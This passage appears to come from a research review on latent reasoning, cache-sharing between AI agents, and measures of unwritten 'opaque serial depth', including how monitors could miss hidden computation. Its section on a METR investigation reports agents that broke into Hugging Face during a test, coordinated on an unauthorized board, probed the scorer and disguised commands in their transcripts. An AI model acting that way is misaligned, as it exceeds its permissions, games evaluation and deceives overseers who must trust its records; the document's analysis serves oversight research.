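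Scrambling the order of the invented tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, close to the original model's 82.4 percent. Accuracy with pause tokens was 78.6 percent. The order of the invented tokens therefore matters, so they do more than act as filler.

The full-bandwidth transformer still writes its reasoning, so it should be compared with the same kind of model without feedback. After 400 billion tokens of pretraining and some instruction tuning, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 70.7 percent of grade-school maths problems with feedback and 68.1 percent with feedback switched off. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text solved 68.4 percent, and one trained on a trillion tokens solved 70.1 percent. The extra passes increased training computation by half, so the design saves text, which is scarce, but saves much less computation, if any. Before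 instruction tuning, feedback also often shortened the written reasoning. This effect weakened after tuning, possibly because the worked examples came from models that have to write out all their reasoning.

### Reading continuous thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited their interpretability work to the maths problems, where the models did need their thoughts. They applied the logit lens to each thought and listed the ten most likely tokens. One problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut on GPT-2, the top tokens at three of the thoughts were 30, 40 and 70, in that order, which are the two products and their sum.

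To check this on a whole test set, they wrote a program that searches the lists for a complete known solution, in which every number appears before the result that depends on it. When the program could also take numbers from the question, it found a solution for 93 percent of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 got right, and for 65 to 71 percent for the other three combinations of method and model. Without numbers from the question, the rates fell to 65 percent for Coconut on GPT-2 and 8 to 17 percent for the others. Most of these models apparently store results in their thoughts and look up the numbers they need in the question. The program found solutions taken from other problems only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so it wasn't just finding chance matches.

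A monitor wouldn't have the solution in advance, so it couldn't search for it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method, which guesses a step from the top number at each thought and tests the guess by changing the question. If the 30 came from 10 × 3, then changing 10 minutes to 12 should change the 30 to 36. Each step was tested three times. For 67 percent of the right answers from Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete chain of steps that passed every test. For 93 percent, it found a chain in which each step passed at least one test. It found such chains far less often for wrong answers, so a missing chain could be a warning that the answer is unreliable.

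When the larger Llama 1B replaced GPT-2, Coconut's score on this measure fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's changed by at most 8. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that both methods learn from human-style solutions, which may be why their thoughts are readable. Models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining might have thoughts that the logit lens can't decode.

Changing the question shows that a thought depends on the right numbers. Whether the answer depends on the thought is a separate matter, which Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tested by intervening on the thoughts of models with up to 8 billion parameters:

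| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Nudge an early thought towards the right answer | 21.5% to 24.1% |
| Replace the thoughts with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that early thoughts are critical and that the sequence encodes a plan which transfers between problems. The table supports a weaker claim. Almost nine answers in ten stayed the same when the thoughts were removed, while substituting written reasoning from elsewhere changed nearly every answer. The model did respond to nudges chosen to favour a particular answer, but a model can be sensitive to an input that normally contributes little. To test for a transferable plan, thoughts were transplanted between problems, and 48.3 percent of the transplants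 moved the model towards the other problem's answer. If that figure counts how often this answer became more likely, it is no better than chance.

They also found that a linear map can turn the thought vectors into something close to the hidden states at the corresponding written steps. This is consistent with the readable numbers that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found. But both sets of vectors come from the same question, so part of the match could reflect the question rather than a shared method of solving it.

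Designs that keep their text make it possible to test how much information the vectors add to the text. Researchers tried to rebuild the full-bandwidth transformer's cache from the text alone, as a provider would need to do when a user resumes an old conversation. After three parallel passes, the model's top prediction matched the original run at 99.88 percent of positions. The rebuilt keys and values differed from the originals by a little over 1 percent, barely more than the numerical noise from running the same computation in a different way.

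Three passes can send a state through only two steps of feedback, so the model's hidden states in these tests barely depended on longer chains of unwritten results, even though the architecture allows a chain as long as the response. This is reassuring, because an overseer with the weights could regenerate the hidden states for a stored transcript with little compute. But the test covered only four maths solutions from a small model whose training never rewarded it for chains of more than two steps. Reinforcement learning on long problems might well teach a model to use longer chains. *Full-bandwidth transformer* lists harder monitoring as a drawback of the design and suggests that monitors read the hidden states directly.

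### Could hidden chains be easier to inspect?

Some people argue that latent models might be safer to oversee than models that write. A continuous thought represents a whole step in one vector, so an interpretability tool could examine that vector instead of a dozen words that all attend to one another. Training a model's replies to sound a certain way can also change its written reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Continuous thoughts look nothing like replies, so this training might distort them less. And if written reasoning is going to lose its plain meaning anyway as training intensifies, overseers will eventually need tools for reading vectors.

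The first point depends on what else is in the vector. A thought that contains a step, two alternatives and an estimate of the answer is harder to separate into its parts than a sentence about one of them. A latent model also still runs through all its layers at every step, and later positions can still attend to the whole cache, so the information is no more concentrated in one place than it is in a model that writes out its reasoning.

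Written tokens also let an observer see exactly what the next pass receives as input, which no tool for reading vectors can do. When a model writes an 8, that input is the token 8. When the logit lens finds an 8 in a continuous thought, the next pass also receives the rest of the vector, which may contain something more important. Having to pass results on as words may also keep a long computation orderly, because the model has to break it into pieces that fit into words. Without that restriction, nothing in training favors steps that a person could follow.

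The point about training pressure is more plausible, but none of these studies tested it. It also applies to the invented tokens, which never appear in replies. Another advantage of these tokens is that there are only 64, so researchers can count them, swap them and look for regularities. Ramji and colleagues found that the model came to use one token far more than the rest, and that token frequencies fall off much as word frequencies do in human languages. They regard the tokens as a possible new interface for auditing. But a skewed distribution doesn't reveal what any token means, and the hidden state at each of those positions carries far more than the six bits needed to identify one of 64 tokens.

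*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell that a model relied on a hint, such as a leaked answer or the user's opinion. It compares a model that writes its reasoning with others whose continuous thoughts had weaker or stronger supervision during training. For the latent models, the monitor can use probes on the hidden states or a method that turns the thoughts back into text. On maths and question answering, monitorability depended more on the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent.

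That result is partly encouraging, because an overseer may still have something to monitor when the written reasoning is gone. But this kind of monitoring requires access to hidden states, which the developer of a closed model has and its customers don't. Simple hints also make it easy for latent models to match written reasoning, which often leaves such hints out. METR's harder clues would make a stricter comparison, because a latent model would have to work them out in its continuous thoughts and the monitor would have to find the steps there.

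## Pipelines of several models

A continuous thought goes from a model's last layer back to its first. Many AI systems also pass intermediate results from one model to another. A coding system, for example, might have one model write a plan, several others carry out parts of it, and another check the result.

Two models can split the digit puzzle in the same way, with A going from 3 to 1 and B from 1 to 7. How much an observer can see depends on what A hands over:

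| Handoff | What B works from | What an observer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "8, 6, 1" | "8, 6, 1", then "4, 0, 7" |
| Text, with a summary for the user | "8, 6, 1" | "Followed the table in two stages and got 7" |
| Hidden states or a cache | Vectors that encode the 1, and perhaps much else | "4, 0, 7" |

### Text between planners and workers

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests a text pipeline in which copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy reads the question and the reasoning of the copy before it. On a set of medical exam questions, the pipeline scored 75 percent with Qwen3-8B, and a single copy scored 53 percent. Output on these questions was limited to 4,096 tokens, presumably for each copy, so part of the gain may come from the pipeline having four times as much room to write. On a 30-problem maths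 contest, the pipeline wrote three times as many tokens as a single copy and solved about one more problem.

Passing text between models loses information, just as it does between the steps of one model. In an example from Fu, Min and colleagues' *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), a model that writes code sends an instruction about where to insert content to a model that writes prose. The instruction doesn't make clear that a certain symbol separates paragraphs, so the second model puts the content in the wrong place.

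The same narrow channel makes oversight easier, because a monitor can read everything that B learns from A if the two communicate only in text. Adding more agents then doesn't lengthen the longest stretch of unwritten computation, as Sheffield and colleagues note, but passing hidden states between agents does.

Even a complete set of faithful traces may not explain what the system did. In the split puzzle, A's trace explains how it got from 3 to 1, and B's explains how it got from 1 to 7. A reader can combine them to see why 3 leads to 7. But suppose an ordinary program asks two copies of A for the third digit. One replies 1, the other misreads the table and replies 4, and the program forwards whichever reply arrives first. The system's answer then depends on the timing of the replies, which none of the traces mention.

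A planner can also divide a task so that no worker learns the overall purpose. Each worker's reasoning may then describe its own part accurately and contain nothing a monitor would flag. The purpose could appear in the planner's reasoning, but only if the planner needed to write it down.

### Reconstructing an attack from messages

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident using more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's raw reasoning.

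From the text, METR could work out that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. METR could also trace which agents assigned work to which others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received assignments from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Such an agent's trace could describe its task faithfully without explaining why the task was assigned. To find out why, an investigator needs the coordinator's transcript and the messages in between.

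Some of the words had meanings that an outsider couldn't guess. The agents called the scorer "causal" because they believed it checked how they had obtained an answer, and they called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen the answer improperly. METR worked out these meanings from context, but it first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a joint project. The investigators didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI.

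The record also had gaps and false entries. The agents used channels besides the main board, and METR's data missed a small part of their communication. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. They did this because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

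If the agents had exchanged caches instead of messages, METR could still have read each agent's own reasoning, but not what the agents passed to each other.

### Summaries written for the user

Some providers show users a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a second model, instead of the reasoning itself. The main model computes its answer from the original tokens, not the summary. Changing the summary therefore can't change the answer, so it would be pointless to cut or corrupt it as researchers do when they test reasoning.

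Summarising a model's written reasoning adds a second step at which the account can become inaccurate. For example, when the model that writes every digit one too high produces 9, 7, 2, 5, 1, 8, a summariser trained on many worked solutions might correct these as errors and report 8, 6, 1, 4, 0, 7. The user would then see correct working, without the only sign that the model was using a private code.

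METR's own report has a version of this problem. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased some of the others. It marked every paraphrase and added a second mark where it was unsure what the original meant. But a paraphrase still repeats any mistake its writer made in reading the original. If METR had finished its report before the third visit, it could have paraphrased "PHASEONE" as a fluent sentence about a project phase, and readers could not have spotted the mistake from that sentence.

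### Giving one model's reasoning to another

A second model, B, can test whether model A's written reasoning means what it appears to mean by trying to use it. B receives the puzzle and A's first five digits, 8, 6, 1, 4, 0, and must answer at once. If B reads the digits in the ordinary way, it looks up 0 and answers 7. If A had used the code that adds one, the last digit would be 1, so B would look up 1 and answer 4. A wrong answer from B would show that A's digits don't have their usual meaning.

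Few experiments test this directly, but several come close. In one, Fu and colleagues had a small model write a short analysis of each question for another small model to read. With an analysis from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on a general knowledge exam rose from 35.5 to 41.0 percent. When the two models swapped roles, Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy fell from 38.4 to 32.1 percent. Each model used the analysis it received, but the analysis wasn't always good enough to help.

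Sheffield and colleagues describe a related experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers trained the base model on reasoning that a model had written after reinforcement learning, once with the original text and once with a paraphrase. Performance was similar. Like Lanham and colleagues' rewording test, this suggests that the text's meaning was useful, rather than its phrasing. However, learning from a set of traces isn't the same as using one trace to answer one question. Sheffield and colleagues also cite evidence that rewording a model's reasoning can moderately lower its accuracy, for instance because hedging words disappear. Perhaps words like "maybe" prompt the model to check a step again.

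None of this shows that the first model used its written reasoning to reach its answer, because reasoning it wrote only to justify that answer would help the second model just as much.

### Draft models

Another common pairing, speculative decoding, has no effect on the answer. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens one at a time. The large main model then checks them all in a single pass, just as it processes a prompt, which gives its own probabilities at every position.

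The program then goes through the guesses in order. Let p(x) be the probability that the main model gives to token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gave it. The program keeps a guess x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x)).

If it rejects a guess, it also discards all the later ones and draws a replacement token x with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose the main model gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 1 a probability of 0.3, while the draft model gives each 0.5. The draft model proposes 6 half the time, and the program always keeps it. The draft model proposes 1 the other half of the time, and the program keeps it with probability 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. So the program keeps a drafted 1 in 30 percent of all cases and rejects it in 20 percent. It replaces each rejected 1 with 6, because 6 is the only token that is more probable under the main model than under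 the draft model. The program therefore outputs 6 in 50 + 20 = 70 percent of cases, which matches the main model's probability.

This works for any two distributions. A token x survives as a guess with probability min(p(x), q(x)). The total probability of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, which is also the number that the replacement rule divides by, so the two cancel. A replacement therefore adds max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and

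min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

The quality of the draft model affects the system's speed but not its accuracy. If the draft model couldn't read the table and guessed digits at random, the main model would reject most of them, which would slow the system down, but it would still reach 7 as often as it does alone. An observer can therefore treat the text as the main model's own, as long as the system uses the exact acceptance rule. A system that accepts near misses to save more time lets the draft model influence what the text says.

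### Sending one hidden state

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, test one of the simplest ways to pass a hidden state between models. They run model A on its prompt up to a middle layer and take the hidden state at the last token. They then pause model B at a middle layer, replace the hidden state at its last token with A's, and let B finish. Neither model needs additional training.

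In one of their games, A reads that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and B has to say which country Alice is in. In another, A reads a tip sheet about three companies and B has to choose which to invest in. A and B are copies of the same model:

| Model and game | No message | Text message | Hidden state | One copy reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, countries | 0% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
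| Llama 3.2 3B, tip sheets | 38.6% | 74.3% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, countries | 2% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tip sheets | 54.3% | 85.7% | 95.7% | 100% |

B can't answer the question about Alice without information from A, so the vector must have carried it. But Ramesh and Li chose the layer by trying every combination on these same games, so the results slightly overstate how well the method works.

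Results on ordinary questions are more mixed. On 100 grade-school maths problems, a 3B and an 8B Llama model solved 58 and 60 percent alone. Together they solved 64 percent when the smaller passed a hidden state to the larger, and 75 percent when they read and revised each other's written answers. One would expect this if a single vector can carry a fact but not a worked solution. Passing a hidden state did better than written debate on several knowledge tests. However, the smaller model alone scored 0 percent on professional law and 11 percent on college biology, where guessing among four options would give about 25. It probably failed to answer in the required form, so its scores are a poor baseline.

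### Merging two caches

Cache-to-Cache, or C2C, passes on far more than one vector and can connect quite different models. Both models process the same question. A small network then takes the keys and values from each, converts the sender's into a form the receiver can use, and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A gate at each layer controls whether the addition goes through. Only the connecting network is trained, to make the receiver predict good responses, and the two models stay unchanged.

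With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three different senders, C2C raised average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests by 10 to 12 points over the receiver alone, and by 3 to 5 points over a text handoff. C2C was also much faster. In one setting it took less than half a second per question, while the text handoff took 1.6 seconds, mostly because the sender had to write 80 tokens. One sender was a base model that scored about 1 percent on the knowledge exam because it did not follow instructions, yet connecting it raised the receiver's score from 35.5 to 44.0 percent.

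It is tempting to conclude that the receiver is drawing on the sender's knowledge. Fu and colleagues ran a control that suggests this is only a small part of the story. They connected Qwen3-0.6B to a copy of itself, which knows nothing that the receiver doesn't. Averaged over the four tests, the results were:

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, fine-tuned on the same data | 41.5% |
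| C2C with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| C2C with Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

The second model's knowledge contributed about a point and a half of the 11 points gained. The rest was available without it. Some came from training, and some perhaps from the extra computation in the connecting network.

In related designs, one network helps another by passing it vectors instead of text. SoftCoT puts a smaller model's vectors into a larger model's prompt. *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*, a 2024 paper by Luyang Liu and colleagues, trains a helper network that reads a frozen model's cache and adds vectors to it, which makes the model better at predicting what follows. In both designs, the helper does some of the computation before the main model writes anything, so the main model's written reasoning can't include that computation.

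### LatentMAS

Zou and colleagues combined continuous thoughts with cache handoffs in a system called LatentMAS. All the agents are copies of one model. Each agent produces up to 80 continuous thoughts, and the program places that agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's. Only the last agent writes any text. The system needs no training beyond computing one matrix that converts final hidden states into something like ordinary inputs. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a similar relay and also restricts it to agents that run the same model, so that the caches match.

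Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS scored 2.8 percent higher on average than the same sequence of agents communicating in text. It produced about 71 percent fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. On the medical questions, Qwen3-8B agents scored 75.3 percent when they passed caches to each other and 75.0 percent when they passed text.

If A and B solved the puzzle this way, B might write "starting from 1, then 4, 0, 7". Every word could be faithful, but the text wouldn't explain where the 1 came from. LatentMAS has a debug mode that turns an agent's continuous thoughts into readable text. This would help an overseer, but the next agent works from the cache, not the translation, so the translation could be wrong without affecting the answer.

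The cache also holds more than a message would, including the agent's instructions, everything it read and its reasoning. An agent that communicates in text can be told to pass on its conclusion and leave out a customer's medical history, but an agent that sends its full cache can't leave anything out. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because it exposes less text, but that would hide the information only from people, including those meant to supervise the system.

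### Swapping in the wrong cache

A higher score doesn't prove that the second model used what the first one worked out, because the cache might help in some general way, as filler sometimes seems to. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the second model a cache from a different question.

In the puzzle, this would mean running A from 5, where three lookups lead to 3, and giving that cache to B. If B continues from 3, it reaches 1. If B answers 7, it did not use the cache and solved the puzzle itself. B can do that only if it has the original starting point, so the experiment is most informative when B cannot solve the puzzle alone.

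Cheng and colleagues therefore began with questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. The sender read four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. They applied the test to LatentMAS, to C2C and to KVComm, which passes on the cache from only some of the layers (11 of 36 here). Averaged over three runs of 500 questions, the receiver's accuracy was:

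| System | Facts given as text | Right cache | Another question's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| KVComm | 99.8% | 31.6% | 22.6% |
| C2C | 99.8% | 23.0% | 22.7% |

LatentMAS passed on the sender's private facts perfectly. When the receiver was given another question's cache, it did worse than guessing, because in about 64 percent of cases it gave the answer that fitted the wrong cache. KVComm passed on a little, and C2C passed on nothing that the test could detect. C2C was at a disadvantage, because its developers trained the connecting network on cases where both models read the same text, while this test required it to transmit random strings that only one model had seen. Still, its result fits the earlier finding that most of C2C's gain doesn't depend on having a different sender.

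Next, they ran LatentMAS on ordinary benchmarks, which the receiver could mostly solve alone. The wrong cache worked about as well as the right one. Qwen3-8B solved 93.7 percent of grade-school maths problems with either cache. On medical questions it scored 75.2 percent with the right cache and 74.8 percent with the wrong one. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the medical score by 14.7 points, so the receiver benefited from having a normal cache, but not from the information in it about the question. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the advantage of the right cache was smaller than the 2.8 points by which LatentMAS was supposed to beat text. The largest difference was 1.5 points, for the smallest model on maths.

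These results weaken the claim that the agents improve their benchmark scores by sharing latent thoughts. An overseer still has reason for concern, because the same channel that added almost nothing to scores on familiar benchmarks delivered private information without error when the receiver needed it, and left no message for anyone to read.

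## Measuring the longest computation that is not written down

Loops, continuous thoughts and cache handoffs all let a system take more dependent steps between one piece of readable text and the next. Opaque serial depth is an attempt to measure how many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in March 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research published their own version in September.

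Layers are too rough a unit for this measurement, partly because people disagree about what a layer is. For example, a normalisation step, which rescales a vector, could count as part of a layer or as a separate layer.

### From layers to operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a model down into small operations that either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. Each operation in a sequence adds 1 to the depth, so multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers side by side has a depth of 1. Adding up the thousand products has a depth of 10, because the quickest way is to add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

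The calculation then goes like this:

1. Draw the whole computation as a graph, including every forward pass and the tokens that link one pass to the next.
2. Mark the points that count as interpretable. The input and the output always do.
3. From each marked point, trace every path back until it reaches another marked point, and add up the operations on the way.
4. Take the longest of these paths.

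For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the four products in two levels and applies the function again, for a depth of 4. The output neuron multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, for a depth of 3.

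The definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size, but nobody can search all such circuits, so in practice researchers work out the depth of one and report it as an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length, counting tokens as interpretable. They also wrote a program that does it automatically:

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
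|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of the extra size goes into wider layers. Context length affects the depth even less. For the 1B model the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds 8. The program misses some shortcuts, so its figures are about 28 percent too high, but it takes seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours.

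Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks side by side, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active for each token. Its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones.

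That is plausible, because experts let a designer add parameters without adding layers. But the example had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, so much of the gap comes from the number of layers, which the designer could have chosen differently. In a later comparison, the same program gives a higher depth for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model (21,235), than for the ordinary Gemma 4 31B (13,750). Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the program counts a step that sorts tokens by expert. The model sorts them only for efficiency and undoes the sort afterwards, so this step adds nothing to the real depth.

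### Redwood Research's version

These figures all depend on which points count as interpretable, a choice that Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model, when it can still choose a different design. Under their rule, a point in the computation is rooted in natural language if it meets three conditions:

- **It starts from human material.** Pretraining has taught the model to imitate text, code, images or other things people can understand, and its outputs at this point begin as samples from that.
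- **Nobody has widened the output.** The point passes on only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as the end of a text. Continuous thoughts, mixtures of tokens and invented tokens all fail this condition.
- **The tokens are still used as text.** Developers have not altered the model so that it treats them as a code for some other kind of data.

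The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could take a model that reasons in vectors and train a natural language autoencoder to turn each vector into a long block of text, and then back into a vector for the next step. Every step would then pass through words, but if the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the text would do little more than carry the vector from one step to the next.

Sheffield and colleagues also require that training send no gradients back through the tokens. They think the three conditions already imply this, but they state it explicitly because such gradients could easily make a readable step unreadable. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this requirement, since its gradients start at the sampled token and don't flow back through it from later passes.

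Ordinary post-training never changes the score, even if it makes the written reasoning unreadable. A company could use reinforcement learning with a harsh penalty on length, end up with text that nobody can follow, and still report the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this deliberately. If the score depended on the resulting text, nobody could calculate it in advance. Companies would also have a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which might make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

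Brown-Cohen and colleagues are less willing to ignore training. They think the reasoning of current models is probably still interpretable, because pretraining shaped it more than reinforcement learning has, but that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change that. The Redwood rule doesn't require anyone to judge when reasoning has stopped being interpretable, but it would also miss that change.

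The measure can also miss what a model learns from another model. If a company trains an ordinary model on text from one that reasons in vectors, the ordinary model keeps its low score, though it may have learned skills it couldn't have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose this kind of training.

### A second bound for the same model

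Redwood's version allows more powerful operations. Each operation can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ operations. One operation can therefore multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply an activation function. Gemma's hidden states use 16-bit numbers, so one 32-bit input can hold two of these numbers.

With these savings, and with some of the normalisation running alongside other work, Sheffield and colleagues bound the depth of Gemma 3 1B as follows:

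- 22 layers whose attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, at 73 each, make 1,606.
- 4 layers whose attention covers the whole context, at 79 each, make 316.
- Producing the next token takes another 32.

The total is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. A depth figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the method used to calculate it. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method to calculate both.

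They also give a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state, S the context length, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 1,976, close to the detailed count. For a model with 100 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a context of about a million tokens, it gives 8,900, or 89 per layer.

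No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model needs about 16 times as many to be twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep allocating it in the usual proportions, depth will rise by about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years. Running a model's layers twice instead of once would add as much depth in a single release as three to four years of growth at that rate.

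DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of two recent models that stand out from the trend, each for a different reason. It repeats a normalisation procedure that adds about 100 steps twice in each of its 61 layers, or about 12,200 in all. Each procedure works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't hold any reasoning worth worrying about. Sheffield and colleagues say that counting these steps is a flaw in their definition.

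Kimi-K3 is a harder case because some of its layers carry a running state from each token to the next, which looks like a hidden chain as long as the text. But such a state can be like a running total, which people usually compute one number at a time but could also compute in fewer sequential steps by adding numbers in pairs. Kimi-K3's layers also have a shallower equivalent, and the definition counts the shallowest circuit, so the score rises only moderately. Sheffield and colleagues still find the extra depth somewhat concerning.

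### Depth in each venue

The table below applies the idea to a standard 100-layer transformer, where computation length is counted in layers for simplicity. T is the number of written tokens, filler tokens or continuous thoughts before the answer, and R is the number of times the model runs its layers. Ordinary written tokens count as readable.

| Venue | Total depth | Opaque depth | Opaque depth if T = 1,000 and R = 4 |
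|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Written tokens | 100(T + 1) | 100 | 100 |
| Filler tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Looped layers with written tokens | 100R(T + 1) | 100R | 400 |
| The same, keeping only the last run's cache | 100R(T + 1) | 100R + 100(R − 1)T | 300,400 |
| Continuous thoughts | 100(T + 1) | 100(T + 1) | 100,100 |
| Two models, T written tokens each, text handoff | 100(2T + 1) | 100 | 100 |
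| Two models, T continuous thoughts each, cache handoff | 100(2T + 1) | 100(2T + 1) | 200,100 |

Written tokens and continuous thoughts give the same total depth, but only continuous thoughts make that depth opaque. At 89 operations per layer, a thousand continuous thoughts would bring the Redwood score to about 8.9 million, over 500 times the highest score for an open model that reasons in text. Writing text alongside the vectors, as the full-bandwidth transformer does, doesn't lower the score, because the longest path can go through the vectors instead of the text.

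Looping only moderately lengthens the hidden chain of computation as long as each run has its own cache. The LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) points out that Huginn, like Ouro, has a memory-saving option that removes this limit by having later runs reuse a fixed number of cache slots. With ten runs and five slots, the sixth run overwrites the first run's slot, so each token can extend the hidden chain by five runs. A company's statement about depth, such as OpenAI's about GPT-6 Astra, is therefore hard to interpret unless the company specifies whether the statement covers one token or the whole response.

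Other designs can also score high without an obvious loop. If a system stores vectors as memories, reads them in a later conversation and writes new ones, the hidden chain can grow with every conversation. Some experimental models update their own weights while they answer, and those updates can carry results from late layers back to early ones. Sheffield and colleagues count both designs as opaque, though they consider the second more debatable. They don't count ordinary training between conversations, because it isn't part of the model's reasoning about a problem.

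The score for invented tokens depends on the definition used. Under Redwood's main definition, they score the same as continuous thoughts because pretraining gave them no meaning. Sheffield and colleagues also consider a simpler definition that accepts any channel narrow enough to pass only a few bits at a time. Under that definition, invented tokens would score as low as English words, even if nobody could read them.

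### DiffusionGemma

The choice of readable steps matters most for diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block until it becomes text. Google DeepMind released one, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. Its developers made it by further training Gemma 4 26B A4B (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026).

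The block, which they call a canvas, holds 256 tokens. At each step:

1. The model runs all 256 positions through its layers in a single pass. Attention has no causal mask here, so a position can read later positions as well as earlier ones.
2. It computes probabilities at every position, and the program samples a token from each.
3. The program keeps the tokens at the positions where the model is most certain and replaces the rest with random tokens.
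4. The program also forms a mixture of token vectors at each position, as Soft Thinking does, and feeds it into the next step together with the tokens.

The program allows up to 48 steps but usually stops after about 12, an average of around 20 tokens per pass. The finished canvas then becomes part of the prompt, and the model starts on the next canvas.

In total depth, DiffusionGemma is shallower than an ordinary model. Writing 256 tokens from left to right takes 256 passes one after another, while a canvas takes at most 48. But an ordinary model produces a readable token after every pass. DiffusionGemma produces a half-finished canvas and 256 mixtures, and whether these count as readable makes an enormous difference. Engels and colleagues ran the program of Brown-Cohen and colleagues both ways, with a context of 256,000 tokens:

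| Model | Opaque depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last two rows describe the same model doing the same computation. The highest figure assumes the model uses all 48 steps. Google says 12 to 16 steps are typical, which would cut that figure to about a third, or roughly ten times the depth of Gemma 4.

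### Are the half-finished canvases readable?

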